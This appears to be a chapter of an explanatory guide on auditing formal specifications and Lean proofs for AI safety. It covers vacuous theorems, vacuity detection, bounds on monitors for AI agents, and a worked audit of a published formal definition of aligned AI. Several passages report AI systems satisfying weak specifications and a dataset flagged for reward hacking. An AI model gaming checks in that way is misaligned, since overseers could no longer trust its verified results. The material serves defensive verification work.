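Misformalisation matters more as AI systems take over writing both programs and proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for a process in which a person writes the specification and an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. He proposes to stop deploying the most powerful neural networks directly and instead have them export what they have learned as verified software. People would not need to read the program or the proof, both of which may be very long, because a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python can check the proof.

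Tegmark and colleagues tested how well this works with a benchmark they released in 2025. It contains 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 for Lean, 3,029 for Dafny (a programming language with built-in verification) and 2,334 for Verus (which verifies Rust programs). An AI system receives a specification and succeeds if the checker accepts its program and proof. The success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. These rates don't rank the languages directly, because each language has its own set of tasks. However, Dafny and Verus do pass much of the work to automatic solvers, while a Lean proof usually needs more of its steps supplied. In an easier task, where the AI system only had to prove an existing program correct, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

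These rates are now out of date. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about the Arm machine code of libsignal, which implements the Signal messaging protocol. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. One of the proven properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.

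A success rate measures how often the checker accepts a program. A weak specification makes acceptance easier, and it also lets the AI system produce any program that meets it, including ones the person would have rejected on sight. Training may favour those programs, because a program that does less is usually easier to prove correct. So a rise from 27% to 100% would show that AI systems can meet the specifications people write, but not that the specifications are good.

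An auditor still has a lot to read. For libsignal, the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that a person has to trust, far more than 300 lines of Python. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 130 hours. That is reasonable for software that so many people use, and the auditor's time is far better spent on those lines than on the proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues also separated the roles. A human guides the agent that writes the specifications, and the proving agents can get a proof accepted only against the approved version.

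*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) applies the point to an everyday case. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit in Lean and got sixteen fixes for bugs and timing faults from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and recommend the method for finding more. But they deny that such a run proves the code correct, because the proof covers only the model and specification that the AI system produced. Their company sells formal verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Gemini episode supports it.

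One way to keep the AI system from influencing the specification is to generate the specification mechanically. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool, rocq-dove, that derives from a Rocq program a theorem that any faithful Lean translation must satisfy. The tool then grades an AI system's translation and proof against that theorem. This works well for translations and rewrites, where an existing program defines the right behaviour. It can't help with a new requirement such as "the agent never leaks customer data", for which no earlier program exists, and any bug in the original program becomes part of the specification.

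### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention, because the intention isn't written in a formal language. But people can test a specification much as programmers test code. They usually start with known good and bad examples and check that the specification accepts the good ones and rules out the bad ones.

The filter from the beginning of the audit fails this test. Its theorem was that every action `gate` returns is on the allowed list. Here are two bad filters with proofs of the same property:

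```lean
variable {Action : Type}

def blockAll (_allowed _proposed : List Action) : List Action := []

def runAll (allowed _proposed : List Action) : List Action := allowed

theorem blockAll_only_allowed (allowed proposed : List Action) :
    ∀ a, a ∈ blockAll allowed proposed → a ∈ allowed := by
  simp [blockAll]

theorem runAll_only_allowed (allowed proposed : List Action) :
    ∀ a, a ∈ runAll allowed proposed → a ∈ allowed :=
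  fun _ h => h
```

The filter `blockAll` returns nothing, whatever the agent proposes, so it is useless but harmless. `runAll` ignores the agent's proposal and returns the entire allowed list, so a server using it would carry out every permitted action each time the agent proposed anything. If the list includes `restartServer`, the server restarts whenever the agent asks to read a file. Both filters fully meet the specification. The original `gate` is a sensible program, but the theorem doesn't cover the properties that make it sensible.

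A stronger specification rules them both out: an action is in the output exactly when it is on the allowed list and the agent proposed it. The original `gate` also satisfies this specification. So does a filter that returns the right actions in reverse order, but if the agent proposes to copy a database and then delete the old one, reversing the two steps destroys the data. The engineer can add that the output keeps the order of the proposals, then look for another bad filter, such as one that drops repeated actions. The process stops when the remaining bad examples no longer matter for safety. If the engineer continued until none remained, the specification would be as detailed as the program, and a mistake in one would then be likely to appear in the other.

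Bad examples can come from old bugs and incident reports. An engineer can also make small changes to the program, such as deleting a check, and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't depend on that check. Good examples reveal when a specification forbids acceptable behavior. For instance, a rule that no customer's address may leave the company would block an invoice addressed to that customer.

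Another method is to write down facts that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove them from the specification alone. For the filter, one such fact is that an empty allowed list lets nothing through, which does follow from the original theorem. A second is that if the agent proposes only allowed actions, they all get through, and a third is that nothing comes out that the agent didn't propose. Neither of these follows, and trying to prove them leads to `blockAll` and `runAll`. Mathematicians do this informally when they try out a new definition on familiar cases. In the Erdős problem, trying to prove that the sums reach 1 and 2 would have been a warning, because under the 1996 wording they don't.

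An independent restatement can reveal misunderstandings that the person who wrote the specification wouldn't think to test for. The auditor gives the plain-English requirement to someone who hasn't seen the formal version, asks them to formalise it, and then tries to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Take the rule that an agent must not delete a backup without approval. One engineer might write that some approval appears in the log before every deletion, and another that every deletion has an approval of its own. The proof fails because a log with one approval followed by two deletions satisfies only the first version. That version lets a single approval cover every later deletion, which is probably not what the person who wrote the rule intended. The proof attempt can't establish which version is right, but it shows the auditor what to ask that person, namely whether one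 approval may cover several deletions.

Having AI systems write the restatements saves enough work that the method can be used everywhere, but the systems may make the same mistakes. Bauer cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one set of tasks, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, even when they differed in developer and size. Two AI systems might therefore misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way and produce formal versions that Lean proves equivalent. For a safety requirement, at least one restatement should come from a person, preferably someone who knows how the deployed system has failed before.

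## Testing whether the theorem is empty

A theorem can match its public description word for word and still give us no information about any system. This usually happens because logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. General statements need this convention. "Every multiple of 4 is even" has to hold for every number, including 3, so "if 3 is a multiple of 4, then 3 is even" has to be true. When no case makes A true, the statement is vacuously true, whatever B is. For example, "every unauthorised deletion set off an alarm" is true of a server without an alarm if nobody has ever made an unauthorised deletion.

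### Five forms of emptiness

Lean accepts all of these theorems, and none of them gives anyone a reason to trust a system.

```lean
-- contradictory conditions
theorem lowRisk (Safe : Prop) (score : Nat) (h₁ : score < 10) (h₂ : score > 20) : Safe :=
  absurd h₁ (by omega)

-- an empty domain
theorem allAgents (Safe : Fin 0 → Prop) : ∀ agent : Fin 0, Safe agent :=
  fun agent => agent.elim0

-- a trigger that never occurs
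def alarm (_time : Nat) : Bool := false
theorem stopsOnAlarm (Stopped : Nat → Prop) : ∀ t, alarm t = true → Stopped t := by simp [alarm]

-- a property that every system has
def Governed {System : Type} (_s : System) : Prop := True
theorem governed {System : Type} (s : System) : Governed s := trivial

-- a conclusion that restates an assumption
theorem restated {System : Type} (Safe : System → Prop) (s : System) (h : Safe s) : Safe s :=
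  h
```

Someone reversed an inequality in `lowRisk`, so the theorem's conditions require a score both below 10 and above 20. No such score exists, so any conclusion follows, as it did from the mistaken axiom about log entries. This time `#print axioms` doesn't reveal the problem, because the contradiction is in the theorem's conditions.

`Fin 0` is Lean's type of natural numbers below 0, which has no members. A real theorem would more likely range over a list of monitored agents that nobody has filled in. The trigger in `stopsOnAlarm` is a possible event, but this model's alarm always returns false, so the theorem holds even if nothing ever stops.

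The theorem `governed` applies to every system, so it isn't vacuous. But its definition of "governed" is the constant "true", so an agent that deletes every backup is governed too. The fault is in the definition, as with the redefined addition sign, and the theorem itself looks fine. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems formalised in Lean, lists this among the patterns that compile without errors.

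`restated` has a real condition and a real conclusion, but they are the same. The repetition is harder to see in a longer theorem. An author might define a reliable monitor as one that blocks every harmful action, then, many files later, assume the monitor is reliable and conclude that no harmful action gets through.

### A server that never receives a request

Hardware engineers encountered this problem decades ago when they began using model checkers, which are programs that explore every state a finite model can reach and report whether a property holds in all of them.

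Suppose an AI agent must get permission from a server before it deploys code. The server has three states: Idle, Waiting (a request is pending) and Granted. It moves from Idle to Waiting if the input `ask` is true, and otherwise stays in Idle. It returns from Granted to Idle. The engineer who wrote the model made two mistakes. Waiting leads back to Waiting instead of to Granted, so no request can succeed. And `ask` is always false, because the engineer hasn't yet written the part of the model that represents the agent.

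The property is that every request is followed by a grant:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{grant})$$

**G** means "at every moment" and **F** means "now or at some later moment". A request is present in Waiting, and a grant is present in Granted. The checker starts in Idle. Since `ask` is false, Idle can only lead back to itself, so the search ends with Idle as the only reachable state. Idle contains no request, so the "if" statement is true there, and the checker reports that the property holds even though the server cannot grant anything.

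To test for vacuity, the checker replaces part of the formula with whichever constant makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy, then checks the model again. For `grant` that constant is "false". Because "false" can never become true, the altered formula holds only if no request ever occurs. It does hold, so the formula would hold with anything in place of `grant`, and the original pass gives no information about grants. For `request` the hardest constant is "true", which requires grants to keep occurring whether or not there are any requests, and that version fails.

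| Formula | Model as written | `ask` free to vary | Both mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (request → F grant) | holds | fails | holds |
| G (request → F false) | holds | fails | fails |
| G (true → F grant) | fails | fails | fails |

Once the engineer lets `ask` vary, the original property fails, and the checker supplies a run that goes from Idle to Waiting and stays there, exposing the mistake that the vacuous pass had hidden. After the engineer fixes that too, the property holds and both altered versions fail, so the result now depends on both requests and grants. When the second formula fails, the checker also supplies a useful example of a run that reaches Waiting, where the original property ensures that a grant follows.

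### Vacuity detection in hardware design

Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant called the problem "antecedent failure" in 1994. Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh at IBM turned it into an automatic test in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), and published a fuller version in 2001. They reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model's description of its inputs). The 20% is a rule of thumb from practice and describes designs that nobody had yet debugged, but professional engineers wrote these formulas for their own chips.

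IBM's test replaces a single part of each formula and works only on formulas of a restricted shape, so the altered formula is never harder to check than the original. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi removed these restrictions in work they later published as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. They define a formula as passing vacuously if it holds and has some part that could be replaced with anything without affecting the result. They applied this definition to every part of a formula, in a much larger logic for describing behaviour over time. One motive was that model checkers produced a counterexample when a property failed, but most gave engineers nothing to inspect when it held.

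Purandare and Somenzi used case studies in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002) to test whether the extra thoroughness was worth having. One was a circuit that multiplies numbers. Its designers had specified that whenever a calculation starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid. The IBM method reported no problems with the circuit's properties. Purandare and Somenzi tried 24 replacements in this formula, and 20 of them passed. When they investigated the passes, they found that the model never set the input that starts the multiplier, much like `ask` in the permission server. They also found that an overflow could corrupt the leading bit of the exponent. Finally, the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so the designers could delete the conditions and claim something stronger.

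The thorough test also produces harmless alarms. In another of their models, philosophers round a table share chopsticks, and a rule forbids two neighbours from holding the same one. The checker flagged the rule only because a shorter formula could express the same thing. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman acknowledged that users regard some vacuity results as meaningless and set out to rank the results by importance. An auditor who gets an alarm therefore has to look at the theorem again and decide whether the alarm matters.

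### Tests for a proof assistant

A model checker can evaluate an altered formula automatically, but in Lean someone has to prove or refute each altered statement, so the same tests take more effort.

The most direct test is to exhibit a case that meets all the conditions. If the conditions in `lowRisk` had been "below 10 and above 5", the number 7 would have been enough. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a faulty theorem in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for AI provers. The problem is about an endlessly repeating word made of the letters a and b. A period is a shift that leaves the word unchanged, and the problem assumes that the word's shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is a natural number, and shifting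 a word by 0 places never changes it. No word could meet the condition, and an AI-generated proof derived a contradiction in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. Trying the theorem on aabaabaab…, with n = 1 and N = 3, would have revealed that the condition fails at 0.

One example shows that the conditions are consistent, but it may be very different from the deployed system. If the only known example is an agent that never acts, the theorem may be useless for agents that do. So the auditor should look for a realistic example, such as one with a long log and some requests that the server refuses. The test also doesn't reveal the problems with `governed` or `restated`, because many cases meet their conditions.

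Specifications also need examples. A proof that two independent restatements are equivalent is useless if no program can satisfy either of them. CLEVER, a benchmark for AI-written verified programs, scores an AI system's specification by whether someone can prove it equivalent to a reference version. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that CLEVER accepts matches between specifications that no program can satisfy. They also judged the reference version to be arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 entries, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Exhibiting one program that meets the specification shows that it can be satisfied, but both versions could still be wrong.

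If no example turns up, the auditor can keep the theorem's conditions, replace its conclusion with `False`, and try to prove the result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated this test with standard Lean tactics. They ran it alongside other checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 faults, each with a machine-checked certificate. That total covers theorems with counterexamples and improper axioms as well as vacuous theorems, and it may count some faults more than once because many problems appear in several versions. A proof of `False` shows that the conditions contradict each other, but failure to find one is only weak evidence that they don't, because a contradiction can depend on facts that the standard tactics don't use.

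*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports such a contradiction, found while formalising a reference work on mathematical functions. One entry lists the points in a quarter of the complex plane where the Fresnel integral equals zero, ordered by distance from the origin. The Lean version listed them from left to right. No such list exists, because some of the points lie arbitrarily close to the quarter's left edge, so none is leftmost. Every AI-based method in the comparison accepted the Lean statement as a faithful translation, and its proof compiled.

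A mechanical test on the finished proof exposed the fault. Mei and Douglas replaced the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and compiled the proof again. A proof that depends on its conclusion should break, but this one still compiled. The test takes little effort and suits long AI-written proofs that nobody will read. However, it needs a complete proof, and it misses a theorem whose conditions contradict each other if the proof doesn't use the contradiction. It is also one of Mei and Douglas's vacuity checks, which raise false alarms. The checks flagged 12 of 617 statements from research projects, and experts found real defects in 4 of those 12.

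The auditor can detect a property that every system has by reusing the method that exposed `blockAll` and `runAll`, this time with a plainly unsafe system. For example, the agent that deletes every backup immediately satisfies `governed`. The same test works on any definition that takes a system as its input, including published definitions of aligned AI.

AI-written programs show how often this can matter. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 solves simple programming tasks in Dafny. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what the output must satisfy. Dafny still checked other properties, such as termination, but a program with the wrong answer could have passed, so Dafny's acceptance is little evidence that this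 system's programs are correct. The 94.7% should not be read as a rate of cheating, because the example in the system's instructions had no postcondition either and Claude was following that pattern.

A postcondition can also be too weak, like the filter's original specification. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program is meant to return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition only requires a number that is at least 0. Training data can contain the same fault. *ExVerus* (2026), a paper on repairing proofs about Rust programs, describes a dataset in which many programs were trivial to verify because their conditions and conclusions were tautologies. Its creators saw this as a sign of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing the task. They had an AI judge vote five times on each task and kept only 67 tasks.

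Substitution tests only the unsafe systems that somebody thinks to try. It also misses `restated`, because an unsafe system doesn't meet the assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Another test is to delete a condition and check whether the proof still works. Suppose a theorem states that no forbidden action occurs if the monitor is running and the log is intact. If the proof works without the first condition, the theorem gives no reason to think that the monitor contributes anything. An unnecessary condition can also be harmless. The library that Mei and Douglas are building includes the identity Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), on the condition that s is not an integer. In Lean the identity also holds for integers, because Lean assigns 0 to a division by zero and to the gamma function where it is undefined. Mei and Douglas kept the condition so that the theorem would match the reference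 work.

Deleting conditions doesn't expose the problem with `lowRisk`, where removing either inequality breaks the proof, or with `restated`, where the proof needs the only condition. To find a restatement, the auditor has to unfold the definitions in each condition and compare the result with the conclusion. Asking how someone would establish the condition for the deployed system also helps. If showing that the monitor is reliable takes as much work as showing that no harmful action gets through, the theorem only restates the problem.

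### Bounds that every system meets

A theorem about a probability can be validly proved and still be empty. For example, a proof that a classifier's error rate is at most 100% is empty because every classifier meets that bound. For a long time, the standard theory of machine learning implied no better bound for large neural networks.

The theory concerns generalisation bounds, which limit a network's error on new examples given its error on the training examples. A simple bound applies if someone can write down the trained network in B bits, using a code chosen before training. With N training examples drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

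$$\text{error on new examples} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For one network fixed in advance, the chance that its training error understates its true error by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). But training can produce any of up to 2^B networks, and the bound has to hold for whichever one results. Multiplying exp(−2Nt²) by 2^B, setting the result equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root.

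For a network with a million 32-bit parameters trained on 60,000 images, and with δ at 5%, the square root is 13.6, so the theorem limits the error rate to 1,360%. If someone can compress the same network to 10,000 bits without losing accuracy, the square root falls to 0.24, and a network with no training errors provably has an error rate of at most 24% on new images. The bound drops below 100% only when the description is shorter than about 173,000 bits, less than a fifth of a bit per parameter.

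In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related theorem to prove that a network sorting handwritten digits into two groups had an error rate of at most about 16%. The measured rate was about 3%. Two years later, Wenda Zhou and colleagues proved an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is slightly informative. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-empty bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. These bounds concern how well a network predicts text like its training text, and they don't limit how often an agent does harm.

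Proofs about a particular network's accuracy raise the same problem. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible for larger networks. At the other extreme, anyone can prove an accuracy of at least 0% without looking at the network. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies within this range. Shorter proofs had to replace parts of the calculation with worst-case estimates, and the errors in these estimates accumulated. When the researchers better understood how a network worked, they could prove a higher minimum accuracy with a proof of the same length.

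For a safety claim, the trivial value may be far below 100%. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's actions is harmful, and a theorem shows that a monitor misjudges at most 1% of all actions. A monitor that approves everything misjudges only 0.1%, so the theorem doesn't show that the monitor is better than no monitor. A bound on the share of harmful actions missed would show this, because a monitor that approves everything misses all of them.

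Whether a theorem is empty also depends on the period considered. Suppose a theorem limits the chance of a violation to 1 in 10,000 for each action, and the agent takes 50,000 actions a day. Adding up these limits gives an upper limit of 5 on the probability of at least one violation that day, which tells us nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem still implies an average of at most five violations a day. That may be good enough if a violation is a badly formatted email, but not if it is a deleted backup.

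## A worked audit of a formal definition of aligned AI

A published definition of aligned AI can be as empty as `governed`, the property that every system has. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises a central theorem of decision theory in Lean and, in Section 9, bases definitions of aligned AI, reward learning and safe exploration on that theorem. Li writes that one of these definitions establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes" and that another provides "an inviolable barrier against catastrophic actions".

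This audit covers the code printed in the first version of Li's paper, from June 2025. The paper's entry in IDEAS, an index of economics research, showed no revision a year later. Li's online code repository may differ from the printed listings. The derivations of the faults below are this reference's own and do not come from a published review. Each is short enough to check by hand.

### The expected-utility theorem

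John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. It concerns an agent who chooses between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome in a finite set. The notation p ≿ q means that the agent considers p at least as good as q. The agent strictly prefers p, written p ≻ q, if p ≿ q holds and q ≿ p doesn't. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. Two lotteries can form a mixture, such as a 60% chance of playing p and a 40% chance of playing r.

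The theorem has four axioms. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent considers at least one of them at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that p ≿ q and q ≿ r together imply p ≿ r. Independence means that if the agent prefers p to q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves the preference. Continuity means that if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. If all four hold, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that

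$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

Each sum is a lottery's expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The proof constructs u by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. In Li's example, these are a holiday in Paris and one in a remote village. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, Rome gets 0.7.

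The theorem places no limit on what the agent values. An agent that prefers catastrophes to every other outcome can satisfy all four axioms, so any conclusion about safety has to come from the definitions that Li adds.

### A continuity axiom that permits only indifference

The first fault is in the theorem itself. Li's Lean version of continuity requires only p ≿ q, q ≿ r and p ≻ r, instead of p ≻ q ≻ r. It still concludes that some mixture with positive weight on both p and r is strictly better than q.

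Suppose q is the same lottery as p. The agent considers p at least as good as itself, so the axiom's conditions hold whenever p ≻ r. The axiom then implies that some mixture of p and r is strictly better than p. For example, if the agent prefers Paris to the village, it must prefer some gamble between the two to a certain trip to Paris. But independence implies that p is strictly better than every such mixture, as Li proves in an earlier claim. The two axioms therefore contradict each other if the agent strictly prefers any lottery to another.

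An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the printed axioms, because continuity never applies to it. No other agent satisfies them, so Li's main theorem, as printed, is only about that agent. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number represents the agent's preferences.

To reveal this fault, the auditor needs to test the conditions on a realistic agent, such as one with utility 1 for Paris and 0 for the village. Finding some agent that meets the conditions isn't enough, because the indifferent agent meets them. Li reports checking that utility-based preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code proves only independence. An attempt to prove continuity would have failed at q = p.

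An "if and only if" theorem includes this test. *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* states its result in that form, so every agent that maximises expected utility must satisfy the axioms. Li's theorem shows only that the axioms imply a utility function. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised the classical theorem in Isabelle with axioms that are necessary and sufficient, so it doesn't depend on Li's code.

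Li later used a similar test in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026), which formalises a different theorem about preferences. For each assumption still unproved, they prove that it holds in every case the theorem is meant to cover, and they call this proof a soundness gate. When they tried one drafted condition on a simple example, they found it was too strong. The paper doesn't revise the 2025 code, but a soundness gate for continuity would have exposed the fault in that code.

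The repair is to require p ≻ q ≻ r. One of Li's later proofs then needs two extra cases. In that proof, Li looks for a mixture of p and r that the agent considers exactly as good as q. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, the mixture is p alone, and if it is indifferent between q and r, the mixture is r alone. The rest of the proof still works.

### Two clauses about safety and human preferences

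Li's definition of aligned AI, `AlignedAIPreferences`, is a Lean structure, which bundles data with conditions that the data must meet. Its conditions include the four axioms, so as printed, the only AI that counts as aligned is indifferent between a good future and a catastrophe. To see whether the rest of the definition works, suppose someone has repaired the continuity axiom.

The field `safetyConstraint` concerns any lottery p that gives a positive probability to a catastrophic outcome x:

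$$\forall p\,\forall x\;\bigl(\mathsf{catastrophic}(x)\wedge p(x)>0\;\rightarrow\;\exists q\;\,q\succsim p\bigr)$$

Li explains this as meaning that there is some other lottery that the AI prefers to p. The formula contains neither "other" nor a strict preference, so q can be p itself. Every agent with complete preferences passes, as a short Lean proof confirms:

```lean
theorem every_agent_passes {L : Type} (pref : L → L → Prop)
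    (complete : ∀ p q, pref p q ∨ pref q p) (p : L) : ∃ q, pref q p :=
  ⟨p, (complete p p).elim id id⟩
```

Li's paper already uses the same expression to prove that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Testing the definition on an obviously unsafe system reveals the fault immediately, because an AI that values only catastrophe satisfies it.

The field `deferencePrinciple` links the AI's preferences to those of people. With ≿ₕ for human preferences, it is

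$$\forall p\,\forall q\;\Bigl(\forall r\,\bigl(p\succsim_h r\rightarrow q\succsim_h r\bigr)\;\rightarrow\;p\succsim q\Bigr)$$

The inner condition is that people rank q above everything they rank p above, which is a reason to think q is the better lottery. But the conclusion is that the AI must rank p at least as high as q. Li's explanation in words swaps p and q in the inner condition, and that version makes sense. The printed version would be right only if `humanPrefs` ran in the opposite direction to the AI's `pref`, so that `humanPrefs p r` meant that people like r at least as much as p. Li doesn't interpret it that way in the explanation.

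Suppose there are two outcomes, "good" and "catastrophe", and people give them utilities 1 and 0. Each lottery is then described by its probability of the good outcome, which is g for p and h for q. People rank p above r when p has the higher probability, so the inner condition holds exactly when h is at least g. The clause therefore requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q whenever p is no more likely than q to turn out well.

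An AI with the opposite values assigns 0 to a good outcome and 1 to catastrophe. Its expected utilities for p and q are 1 − g and 1 − h, so p's is at least as large as q's exactly when h is at least g. This AI passes both tests, but an AI with the same values as people fails the second. If p is certain catastrophe and q is a certain good outcome, the clause requires the AI to consider p at least as good as q, but an AI with human values assigns 0 to p and 1 to q.

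Testing the definition on one good system and one bad one reveals this fault. The good system is the more important test here, because a definition that rejects an AI with human values is wrong about what it was meant to describe. A definition that admits a bad AI might only need another condition.

Swapping the letters back isn't enough, because `humanPrefs` is a field of the structure, so whoever presents an AI as aligned can choose which human preferences to compare it with. If they entered the AI's own preferences, any AI would satisfy the corrected clause. If p beats everything that q beats, then p beats q, since q is at least as good as itself. The human preferences have to be fixed before anyone presents an AI, as the list of catastrophic outcomes already is.

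Li cites "machine-checked guarantees" as a contribution of this part of the paper, but the listing contains a definition and no theorem. Lean accepted this definition, as it did the definition of `governed`, but that shows only that both are well-formed.

### An inconsistent axiom about learned rewards

Reward learning means fitting a utility function to records of which options people preferred. Li's `RewardModel` has two fields: a utility function and a preference relation. An axiom called `reward_learning_vnm_compliant` states that a reward model's preferences are complete and transitive if the dataset has sufficient coverage and contains no pair in both orders, and the reward model agrees with every pair.

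This axiom is inconsistent with the definitions around it. By default, the preference relation comes from the utility function, but Lean lets anyone who builds a `RewardModel` override that default. Take two different lotteries, p₀ and q₀, and a dataset whose only entry records that people preferred p₀ to q₀. Then build a reward model whose preference relation holds only for that pair. It meets all three conditions, so by the axiom its preferences are complete. Completeness requires p₀ to be at least as good as itself, but the relation does not hold between p₀ and itself. From this contradiction Lean can derive any statement, as it could from the faulty axiom about log entries.

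If the preferences do come from the utility function, no axiom is needed. With Li's definitions in place, this proves the conclusion:

```lean
variable {X : Type} [Fintype X] [Nonempty X] [DecidableEq X]

theorem utility_prefs_ok (u : X → ℝ) :
    IsPrefRel (fun p q : Lottery X => expectedUtility p u ≥ expectedUtility q u) :=
  ⟨fun _ _ => le_total _ _, fun _ _ _ h₁ h₂ => le_trans h₂ h₁⟩
```

`IsPrefRel` is Li's name for a relation that is complete and transitive, and the proof works because ≥ on numbers is both. The theorem needs no conditions about data, so it still holds if Li's three conditions are deleted. The result therefore doesn't depend on learning, and it holds even for a reward model that gives every outcome 0. That reward model agrees with every possible dataset, because the test for agreement requires only "at least as good", although a comment in Li's code describes each pair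 as a strict preference.

In the code, a dataset has sufficient coverage if it isn't empty, so a single comparison between two lotteries is enough. A comment describes this as a simplified implementation, which is reasonable in a sketch, but the main text describes the same code as giving "necessary and sufficient conditions on preference datasets".

No printed proof uses this axiom, and the axiom listing would show any that did. By comparison, *Formal verification of the Intmax protocol in Lean* states that one of its axioms makes its Lean environment inconsistent, and restricts that axiom's use. Li says that another result, `alignment_with_learned_reward`, gives "end-to-end formal guarantees from data to aligned behavior". The listings include neither its statement nor its proof, so an auditor with access to the full code should check that result's axioms first.

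### A safety guarantee supplied by the user

For safe exploration, Li defines a structure for policies, which are rules that give each possible action a probability in each situation. The structure includes a safety score for every action in every situation, a minimum acceptable score, and a field called `safety_guarantee`, which requires every action with a positive probability to score at least the minimum. This field is a condition, though Li describes it as a theorem, so whoever builds a policy has to supply the proof that it holds.

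Defining a safe policy this way is fine if someone else sets the scores, but in Li's structure the person who builds the policy also chooses the scores and the minimum. They can give every action a score of 0 and set the minimum to 0. A policy that always deletes every backup then has a valid safety guarantee. As with the human preferences, the repair is to set the scores and the minimum in advance. The builder would then have to prove that a particular algorithm never chooses an action that scores below the minimum.

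The listing's only lemma, `safe_exploration_preserves_vnm`, is that comparing actions by expected utility gives complete and transitive preferences. The structure already contains a field with that statement, and the proof just returns the field. Unfolding the definitions reveals this, as with `restated`. The field also adds nothing, since `utility_prefs_ok` proves the statement for every utility function. The statement doesn't involve the policy's choices, so a policy that always picks the worst action satisfies it. Li also refers to a proved limit on regret, meaning how much worse the policy does than the best available one, but the paper doesn't include the code for `verified_regret_bound`.

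The last listing is meant to extract a utility function from an agent's preferences, but its function `vnm_utility_construction` returns 0 for every outcome, and a comment calls it a placeholder. The sample agent compares lotteries over four technology shares. It rates every lottery as at least as good as every other, so it is indifferent between them, though Li's comment describes it as always preferring the first option.

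Two of the faults cancel out. The printed continuity axiom allows only indifferent agents, and the placeholder, which assigns everything a utility of 0, represents those agents correctly. The placeholder would become wrong as soon as someone repaired the axiom. Another comment gives the output as 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google, but the printed code can't produce those numbers, and the commands that would run it are commented out. Running the code on a single agent with a known preference would have exposed the placeholder.

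### A repaired definition

Several of Li's results still hold because their proofs don't use the faulty axiom. These include the results that expected-utility preferences satisfy independence and that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their scale and zero point. Repairing continuity can save the main theorem too, but the appendix gives the last steps of its proof in words rather than Lean, so they still need a machine check. The paper also prints no axiom list for the theorem. If a completed proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, it would be a sound formalisation of a classical result. It would support the claim that an AI with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises some utility function, but not the claim that the AI is aligned.

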